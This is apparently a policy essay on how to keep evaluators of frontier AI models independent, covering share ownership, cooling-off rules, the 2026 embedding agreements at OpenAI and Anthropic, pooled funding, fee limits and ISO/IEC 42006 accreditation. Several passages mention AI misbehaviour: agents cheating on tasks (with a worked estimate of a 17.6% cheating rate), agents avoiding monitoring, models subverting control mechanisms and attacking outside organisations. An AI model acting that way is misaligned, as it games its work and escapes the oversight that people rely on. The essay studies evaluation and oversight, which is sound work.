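**Divestment** means selling the shares. American rules for auditors of listed companies in effect require it, because they ban everyone on the audit team from having any direct financial interest in the client, however small. The ban also covers their spouses and dependants, the people who supervise the audit and the partners in the lead partner's office. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a looser rule, under which lead auditors would hold no direct equity in the company and would disclose indirect interests, such as holdings in a fund that owns its shares. Everyone else on the audit could keep their shares if they disclosed them.

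**Cooling-off** rules set a minimum time between working for a developer and evaluating it, or the reverse. The American one-year rule for auditors disqualifies an audit firm only when a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client less than about a year after working on the audit. Someone who moves from the client to the audit firm may not help audit any period in which she worked for the client. That limit would be difficult to copy in AI, since a new model may contain code, data and safety methods that an evaluator worked on at the developer years earlier.

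**Exclusion** bars an evaluator altogether. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would exclude organisations that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 does not expressly bar an evaluator controlled by a competitor of the developer it assesses. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the work. A small stake without control seems tolerable if OpenAI knows about it, but a controlling stake should rule the evaluator out.

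The staff of CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute come under general rules for public employees. British civil servants have to declare shares whose value they could affect through their work, including those of their partners and children, and follow instructions to keep, sell or manage them. The American rules are more detailed:

| Tie | US auditors of listed companies | *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal | US federal employees, including CAISI's |
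|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | No direct holding of any size for the audit team and some others | No direct equity for lead auditors, disclosure for the rest of the team | No part in a matter that affects the holding, with exemptions for small amounts of public shares |
| Former employer | No auditing of periods in which they worked there | A cooling-off period of unstated length, with exceptions | Normally recusal for one year, which the agency can waive |
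| Next employer | Must report job talks and leave the audit; one-year rule for senior financial posts | A cooling-off period of unstated length | No part in a matter that affects a company with which they are discussing a job |

The audit and federal rules would have required the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic to leave the assessment. Even a small organization could adopt that rule, because it would lose one person from one project for a few weeks.

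### What remains of a $100,000 conflict

Some of these remedies would change little for the tester with $2 million of shares. Suppose she left the developer recently and her finding would still lower the share price by 5%.

| Remedy | Her loss if the price falls 5% | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $100,000 | Readers know about the shares but not whether they affected her choices |
| Recusal | $100,000 | She does not write the report, but her colleagues know what it could cost her |
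| Divestment | $0 | Loyalty to old colleagues, and perhaps the hope of going back |
| One-year cooling-off | $100,000 | She has more distance from her old work but still owns the shares |
| Exclusion | $100,000 | She has no influence, and the team loses her expertise |

Only selling the shares removes her financial interest. Waiting can increase it, since her potential loss would double to $200,000 if the share price doubled during the year. A cooling-off rule that doesn't cover shares therefore addresses her loyalty but not her financial interest. At the current price, selling 90% of the shares would cut the potential loss to $10,000, which would still matter to most people. If she moved the whole $2 million into an index fund in which the developer made up 3%, the same fall in the developer's share price would cost her about $3,000, which hardly justifies losing a good tester.

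An evaluator who owns shares in the developer has to sell them before she sees any confidential results. If she sold after finding a flaw, she would pass her loss on to a buyer who knew nothing about it, and could be breaking the law. A blind trust, in which a manager makes the investment decisions without telling her, would not help until the manager had had time to sell the shares, because until then she would know that the trust held them.

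If an evaluator cannot sell her shares, recusal is the best available remedy. She should not choose the tasks, advise on scoring, read drafts or be named on the report. This may be hard to enforce in a team of six.

### Strict rules and a small pool

Strict rules could leave too few people to do the work. In a made-up example, suppose that 100 people can lead a certain kind of evaluation and that 60 of them have worked for one of four developers, 15 at each. Banning anyone who has ever worked for any developer would leave 40 people, while banning only former employees of the developer under test would leave 85. If only five of those 15 former employees had left in the past year, a one-year cooling-off period would leave 95.

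A rule on shares could exclude more evaluators. If half of the 60 still owned shares in some developer and could not sell them, a ban covering the tested company and its rivals would leave 70 eligible. Developers could ease this shortage by buying back shares from former employees who become evaluators, at a price fixed before the evaluation starts. They would lose little by doing so, and a developer that refused would help make its own critics ineligible.

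Brundage and colleagues suggest another way to let former employees take part in audits. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, while someone else led it. The auditors would have to justify and prominently disclose any such exception. Brundage and colleagues concede that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work, and they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Signing would give lead auditors a reason to check the subcontractor's work, but it would not make them able to check it.

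Someone with a narrow task can still have a lot of influence. A subcontractor who elicits a model's capabilities may largely determine the result. If she does it half-heartedly, the low score will make the model look less dangerous than it is, and the lead auditor would have trouble noticing her lack of effort.

A better basis for the exception is whether others can check the finding. If a former employee with shares finds a way round a safeguard, her colleagues can repeat the attack, so her conflict hardly matters. If she reports that she searched for two weeks and found nothing, readers have to trust both her skill and her effort. She should be free to look for flaws, but someone without ties to the developer should repeat at least part of the search before the report describes the safeguard as sound.

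## Dependence on developers for money, access and permission to publish

An evaluator that owns no shares in a developer and has no personal ties to it may still depend on it for money, computing credits, access to the next model and permission to publish. METR refuses money from developers but still needs access to their models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with a company. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

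Fees create the most familiar problem. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

The amount of free computing credit a developer gives an evaluator can change the result, because a model may do better when it can use more tokens, as in the AI Security Institute's hacking test. A developer could get a lower score by funding only a small budget, without asking the evaluator to change its report.

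The pressure created by evaluators' need for renewed access is less visible, because nobody has to make a threat. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be careful if they want developers to "let us back in".

A developer with a veto over publication can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. If it commissions ten assessments and withholds the three that turn out badly, the seven published reports may each be accurate but together make the developer look safer than it is.

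### The embedding agreements of 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. This reduces the risk of missing something important, but it gives the developer more control over the evaluator's working conditions.

OpenAI held a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

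Anthropic has agreements with the British firm Faculty and with METR. The six METR employees who began working inside Anthropic in October have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

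Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need permission to publish. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when the system was announced. "Independently evaluated" could therefore describe different arrangements at the same company.

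On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents their work as an independent evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but the four have different tasks and terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce also says its access is not "employee-like".

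METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and will set its own priorities. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but an assessment written mainly for the developer does little to inform the public.

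The published terms differ most on what outsiders may learn:

| Agreement | Access | Limits on publication | What the evaluator may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | Code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only, which OpenAI may redact | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Broadly that of internal risk assessors | No prior approval, but redactions in set categories | It may describe and dispute them without revealing the content |
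| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Selected models, training data and approved staff | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | It may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions, and no results on internal-only models may appear | It may say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

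### OpenAI's critics and its reply

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

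If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a hidden failure might therefore have to let her employer know first. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers may never learn what the employee said.

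Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of some assessment teams and gives assessors different amounts of time and access. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. Transluce confirms that OpenAI must approve its staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a developer could use them to exclude the person most likely to find a problem.

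OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that public reports from independent assessors can give people a clearer view of how developers manage risk.

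OpenAI's defence is fair for a first pilot, and four outside teams will see material that outsiders rarely see. But the defence doesn't explain why the company promised more in September. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will at least publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused, so readers can see whether the relationship deepens.

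### The dispute over publication rights

In October Reuters reported on talks over who would have editorial control of embedded evaluators' reports, and on a proposal to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The companies fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before a report appears, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

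It is reasonable to delay publication while the developer fixes a problem. If METR finds a way for agents to avoid monitoring, publishing the method before OpenAI has blocked it could help an attacker. The delay needs a fixed end, though, or an unfixed problem could stay secret indefinitely. Trade secrets also justify some redactions, but the developer is poorly placed to judge which ones, because the same paragraph may contain both a trade secret and a finding that embarrasses the developer.

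Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides what falls within the agreed redaction categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. It would be better for a neutral person bound to secrecy to settle disputes over redactions, preferably within days. OpenAI lets Transluce appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. This means people above management will see critical findings, but the committee still belongs to the organisation under assessment.

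METR said that Anthropic's redactions to its report of 5 November included some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. After an 11-week investigation, METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

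Anthropic may have had a good reason, since an account of what does and does not slow down AI research could help its rivals. But outsiders cannot check one of the most important steps toward METR's conclusion. METR was at least able to say that the material was missing, which it could not have done on its own under the terms of the July pilot at OpenAI.

The effects of the proposed bar on working at two laboratories depend heavily on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. If it only stopped one person from working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it would protect secrets with little disruption, because an evaluator could send different people to each. If it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies. A commercial evaluator would be worse off, because all its income from embedding staff would come from one developer at a time and it could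 not easily afford to lose that client.

### What evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum working conditions, such as access and time. Evaluators report the conditions they worked under so that readers can judge the results accordingly. Transluce will use AEF-1 in this way for its OpenAI pilot.

This is useful even when the developer refuses a condition. A finding of no deception means much less if the evaluator had six weeks and could not publish results on internal models. But AEF-1 becomes a real minimum only if evaluators turn down work that falls short of it, and a developer can then look for an evaluator that will accept worse terms. The White House accord makes that fairly easy because it refers loosely to an "auditor or evaluator".

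The letter that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed in September 2026 aims higher. Its signatories include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI. They urge developers to:

- rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control
- choose evaluators that disclose their conflicts of interest and reduce them
- give access to several evaluation groups
- give all of these groups the same access as the company's own safety staff

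Neither company meets all of these demands. Anthropic comes close on access, but for only one group so far. OpenAI has admitted four groups, but on narrower and unequal terms. Both can remove material from reports, so neither gives evaluators full editorial control. Prohibiting all redactions would be hard to defend, because a report could expose customers' data or a working attack. It would be more reasonable to demand that the evaluator alone write the conclusions and always be allowed to say that something is missing.

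Having several evaluators matters most when a developer decides whether to renew access. If only one evaluator knows the developer's systems well, the developer can punish it by ending the relationship, and nobody else can quickly take over. With three such evaluators, the developer would have to explain why it had dropped the most critical one. The three would still need some freedom to publish, or they might compete to please the developer.

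### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who hires and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly emissions audits. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different arrangement.

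With the state's pollution regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
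3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which poor equipment would not easily explain.

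Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new arrangement. Because these were the same firms, the difference came from their incentives rather than from better training or more honest staff.

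Every plant in the treatment group got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show what central payment, or either of the other changes, does alone. The accuracy bonus was added later for all the treated plants, but by then the auditors had had a year to learn that someone was checking them. Comparing the two years therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of that experience.

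To separate just assignment, payment and back-checks, the researchers would have needed a group for every combination:

$$2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8 \text{ groups}, \qquad \frac{473}{8} \approx 59 \text{ plants in each}$$

With so few plants in each group, they might have detected only large effects. A government that copied only the central payment could not cite the 80% reduction as evidence for its policy.

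AI evaluations are also harder to check than smoke measurements. A second inspector can repeat a chimney reading and get roughly the right answer, but two skilled teams may disagree in good faith about what a model can do. Gujarat had enough auditors with similar skills to assign them at random. In frontier AI, a random draw might send a hacking specialist to test for biological risks. A workable system would draw from the few evaluators qualified for the particular test, and for some tests there might be only two.

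A central body could start with tests that are easy to repeat. For example, it could assign evaluators to check transcripts for cheating and have a second team reread a random sample. This would apply all the measures used in Gujarat to one kind of work, instead of applying only one of them to every kind.

### Who paid for credit ratings before 2008

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, worries that AI evaluation could repeat the mistakes of the credit-rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage-backed bonds they sold. A bank could seek preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the one that gave the most favourable opinion.

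According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Payment does not explain all of these downgrades, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

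An older change in who paid for bond ratings gives better evidence on the effect of payment alone. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared their ratings of the same corporate bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and the difference disappeared once S&P charged issuers too. S&P's ratings rose mainly for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit. The switch was not random, so something else that changed in 1974 could have contributed, but it is hard to think of another cause that would fit this pattern so well.

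Large clients seem to have had more influence over credit ratings. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that mortgage securities from large issuers later lost more value than similarly rated securities from small ones, especially those sold between 2004 and 2006. Evaluators of frontier AI may be open to the same influence, because their only possible clients are a handful of large developers.

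A rating agency could work from documents about the mortgages, but an AI evaluator needs the developer to give it access to the model. Changing who pays would therefore reduce an evaluator's dependence less than a rating agency's. Commercial evaluators are the most similar to rating agencies, since they need the fee as well as the access.

### Pooled funds

Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie made a detailed proposal for a fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators that worked with a single company would have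 to rotate after a set period.

A pooled fund needs to choose the evaluator as well as pay it, because an evaluator chosen by the developer would still have a reason to please the developer. The fund also needs power over access. Otherwise, a developer could accept the fund's choice and then give the evaluator only a week with an old version of the model.

A voluntary pool can make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but still leave them dependent on the industry. If six developers contribute equally, an evaluator that gets $2 million from the pool receives about $333,000 from each. No single developer could do the evaluator much harm by leaving, but all six could threaten to leave if the fund kept choosing severe evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to help start the fund, so independent control of it is especially important.

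A compulsory levy would be safer. American listed companies must pay a fee that finances the PCAOB, the board that oversees their auditors, and they cannot withhold it even if they dislike an inspection. A public body could also choose the evaluators, as the state would under one California proposal.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. National banks in the United States pay fees that support their federal supervisor, so taking industry money does not by itself disqualify an examiner. But bank examiners have a legal right to enter, while METR is embedded at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. A legal right of entry would be more valuable to such evaluators than a government grant. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 what governments could do for them, including paying them and securing their access and independence.

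### A limit on fees from one client

Until such a fund exists, a simpler safeguard is to limit how much an evaluator earns from one developer. The accountants' international code of ethics does this for auditors of public-interest entities, such as listed companies and banks. If one such client provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm has to consider whether a review by an outside accountant, done before the firm issues its opinion, would reduce the threat to its independence. If so, it has to arrange the review. If the client's share stays above 15% for five years, the firm normally has to give up the audit.

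Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million in fees, of which $2 million comes from one developer. That is 20%, so the developer would exceed the threshold. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, losing this client would put eight jobs at risk. With $8 million from its other clients, the most the evaluator could take from the developer, in millions of dollars, is given by:

$$\frac{x}{8+x} = 0.15 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 1.41$$

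It would therefore have to give up about $590,000 of work for the developer. It could instead keep the $2 million and find another $3.3 million from other clients, but that would probably be harder for a small evaluator.

The code was written for firms that live on fees, and it fits AI evaluators awkwardly. The same $2 million could lead to quite different figures:

| How the evaluator counts its income | Developer's share |
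|---|---|
| All $10 million is fees | 20% |
| The developer also gives $1 million of free credits, which count as income | 27% |
| Half of the $10 million is donations, and only fees count | 40% |
| The evaluator takes no fees but needs access to the developer's models | 0% |

The last row describes METR's position and shows that a fee limit cannot measure dependence on access. A good rule for AI would count donations and free credits, and require the evaluator to state separately how much of its work relies on access the developer can withdraw.

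Even a limit on money alone would be hard for commercial evaluators to meet. If an evaluator earned all its income from equal fees paid by the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would provide 16.7%, which is over the threshold. It would need a seventh client of the same size, or at least 10% of its income from elsewhere. An outright ban on exceeding the limit would therefore push evaluators out of the field or towards large consultancies, whose other business makes any one developer's fees a small share of their income. But a consultancy that also sells the developer other services has more to lose than the evaluation fee, so the rule should count those services too.

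The outside review is the part most worth copying now. An evaluator that gets more than 15% of its income from one developer could ask another evaluator that has no large contract with that developer to read its evidence before publication. The reviewer would need the unredacted report, and the developer would have to agree to this before the work began.

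## Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 and related standards

A limit on fees or a rule about outside review works only if somebody checks that evaluators follow it. Accreditation bodies do much of this checking for food laboratories and the firms that certify factories. Since July 2025, they have had an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers who audit companies' AI management systems. There is no such standard specifically for evaluators who test frontier models, though the general standard for testing laboratories could cover some of their work.

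### From the accreditation body to the developer

In January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, the assurance firm Desai runs, had certified its AI management system. ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited Schellman. A different standard applies to each of these three organisations.

| Organisation | Standard it has to meet | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body (ANAB) | ISO/IEC 17011 | Whether the certifier is competent and impartial |
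| Certification body (Schellman) | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether the developer's management system meets the standard |
| Developer (Anthropic) | ISO/IEC 42001 | Its own AI risks and controls |

Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under mutual recognition agreements, so that a certificate or test report from one country is accepted in others. ISO writes the standards but does not accredit anyone. Microsoft calls its certifier, Mastermind, "ISO-accredited", a common shorthand that can wrongly suggest ISO assessed the certifier.

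Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company assesses its AI risks and chooses its own controls. An annex lists possible controls, and the company records in a "statement of applicability" which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The certifier checks whether those choices follow from the risk assessment and whether the company does what it has written down. Manimbo (2026) writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard does not regulate AI outputs or require particular technical approaches. He leads Schellman's ISO and AI services and has no commercial reason to understate what the firm's certificates cover.

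### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifiers of any management system, such as one for quality or information security. ISO (2025) added requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB, lists these alongside the general ones.

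**Competence** depends on the role. People who select the audit team need less technical knowledge than the auditors, and those who review the audit report need most of what the auditors know. Each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
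- at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years

A team leader must normally have taken part in three audits under someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people could have met that condition in 2025, so information-security audits can count instead until the end of 2027.

An annex sets out how to calculate audit time. The certifier may divide the hours among its team but may not reduce the total, and must add time for each failure to meet the standard. Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours for a set of model tests has no comparable protection.

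Impartiality rules stop a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment", or outsource the certification audit. The client still pays the certifier.

Reporting rules require the certifier to explain that the audit relied on a sample. People who did not carry out the audit make the initial certification decision. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability. It must also make clear that certification does not authorise labels on products, so a developer cannot use it to market a chatbot as certified. The full report goes to the client, and these rules do not require the client to publish it.

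Two of the rules would also improve the embedding agreements of 2026. Under the first, the certifier must ask before an audit what confidential information the client will withhold. If the certifier needs that information to do an adequate audit, the audit cannot take place until the client grants access. Under the second, the client may object to a named auditor, but the certifier has to change the team only if the objection is valid. Transluce's staff, by contrast, cannot start until OpenAI approves them.

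### Who has accreditation, and who has certificates

In 2025 UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, named seven certifiers that were close to finishing its pilot: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another 12 were applying. BSI was the first to receive UKAS accreditation, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025), and also had accreditation from the Dutch body RvA. UKAS has since accredited ISOQAR and LRQA. The pilot has ended, but UKAS still accepts applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

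ANAB has accredited at least six certifiers. Schellman was an early one. *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) announced DEKRA's accreditation in November 2025, and DQS (2026) and BSI (2026) followed in February and March. ANAB has also accredited Perry Johnson Registrars and the accounting firm Sensiba. Intertek (2025) received its accreditation from JAS-ANZ, which serves Australia and New Zealand. None of these organisations is among the best-known evaluators of frontier models.

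Several large developers have certificates, but the scopes differ:

- **Anthropic** has one for its AI management system. Schellman issued it six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out.
- **Google** has one that covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The list does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.
- **Microsoft** has certificates for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models.
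- **OpenAI** lists security and privacy certificates in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports that the Azure service includes OpenAI models. A customer can therefore use an OpenAI model through a certified service even though OpenAI lists no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's certificate covers how Microsoft manages the service and is not evidence of how OpenAI trained or tested the model.

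Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot was recertified in 2026 with no failures to meet the standard, a year after its first certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, full recertification normally comes in the third year, after surveillance audits in the first two. The 2026 audit was probably a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system, so parts of it may not have been checked.

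### What a management-system auditor would miss

Suppose an auditor who meets every requirement of ISO/IEC 42006 examines how a developer handles the risk that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. She can check whether the developer identified the risk, assigned responsibility for it, ran the planned tests and acted on the results. She might find that managers released a model before anyone had read the test report, which would be serious. But if the report shows a low score, she cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the testers failed to elicit it.

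The knowledge the standard requires includes AI terminology, data quality, bias, risk management, law and the client's business, but not elicitation or weapons. A microbiologist who could judge a model's answers would probably not qualify as an auditor, because she would lack four years in information technology or data protection. She could join as a technical expert, but an auditor would have to accompany her. These rules are reasonable for auditing a company's procedures but poorly suited to staffing a test of a model.

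Anthropic's announcement listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the main elements of its certified management system, but the company's monitoring missed its models' attacks on outside organisations in 2026. The certificate may not have covered those tests, and no such system prevents every mistake.

### Which standard fits which task

Accreditation bodies use other standards for other kinds of assessor, and some of them come closer to what model evaluators do.

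| Standard | Type of organisation | Evaluation task it fits | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratory | Running a repeatable test and reporting a number, such as how often an agent cheated | Open-ended red teaming, in which each step depends on the last |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Examining something and judging it against requirements, such as whether a test environment is sealed | Estimating how capable a model is |
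| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifier | Deciding whether a named version of a model meets published requirements | Models for which nobody has agreed the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with 42006 | Management-system certifier | Checking how a company finds and handles AI risks | Any claim about what a model can do |

ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify individuals, and TRECCERT has ANAB accreditation under it for certificates in auditing AI management systems.

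Inspection deserves more attention than it gets. An inspection body may use professional judgement where the requirements are general, which suits red teaming and much of what METR's embedded staff do at Anthropic. Test environments are the best place to start because the requirement is clear. The model must have no route to the internet except those the test allows. An inspector can look for any other route, and a second inspector can repeat the search.

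Product certification is the furthest from being usable. It would need agreed limits on what a model may do and tests good enough to show that the model stays within them. ISO notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can form part of a product certification scheme. The certificate could save the product certifier from rechecking records already covered by the management-system audit, but it could not replace a test of the model, because that audit does not include one.

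### An eight-person evaluator applies

Suppose an evaluator with four engineers, two biologists, a statistician and a director applies for accreditation as a testing laboratory. It looks for cheating in the transcripts of coding agents and tests whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Its small size does not disqualify it, because ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories with any number of staff.

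The evaluator proposes a scope for its accreditation, which is the list of tests it wants covered. In Poland, a laboratory at the Łukasiewicz institute for AI and cybersecurity has an ISO/IEC 17025 certificate from the Polish Centre for Accreditation. *Certyfikat Akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2025) refers to a separate document for the accredited activities, so a client who saw only the institute's name would not know whether the accreditation covered any test of an AI model. Our evaluator might describe its first service as "detection of exploits in transcripts of software agents", which is narrow enough for an assessor to examine, whereas "AI safety testing" is too broad.

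The evaluator developed its own method, so it has to validate the method by showing that it works for the intended use. It collects 200 transcripts, of which 60 contain planted exploits and 140 are clean. Staff who do not know which transcripts contain exploits find 54 of the 60 (90%) and wrongly flag 7 of the clean ones (5%). With only 60 exploits, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 80% and 95%.

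**Measurement uncertainty.** The evaluator then does a real job. It reads 400 runs that an agent appeared to complete successfully and flags 80 of them, or 20%. Some of these are false alarms, and it has missed some exploits. The best estimate of the true share of cheating corrects for both:

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 0.176$$

The agent probably cheated in about 17.6% of these runs, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 24% after allowing for chance in the 400 runs and in both error rates. The false-alarm rate adds more to this uncertainty than the detection rate does, so extra clean transcripts would help the evaluator more than extra planted exploits. Reporting only the raw 20% would leave out both the correction and the uncertainty.

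The interval is valid only if the new agent cheats in much the same ways as the agents in the validation set. If the new agent hid its exploits better and the evaluator found only half of them, the true share would be 33%, far outside the interval. An assessor should therefore ask how the evaluator would notice that its method had stopped working.

Established laboratories do this kind of calculation too. According to *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* (2024), about 65,000 accredited testing laboratories have to evaluate or at least estimate the uncertainty of their results. In a survey, testing laboratories rated their own knowledge of the subject slightly lower than their assessors rated theirs. In frontier AI, evaluators could easily know more than their assessors, since few assessors will have run an agent test. An accreditation body could hire experts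 from other evaluators, but those experts might be competitors or friends of the applicant.

**Proficiency testing.** ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where this is possible and appropriate. No regular proficiency-testing scheme exists for reading agents' transcripts, so the evaluator could swap unlabelled transcripts with two other teams and compare results. This should satisfy a reasonable assessor for now.

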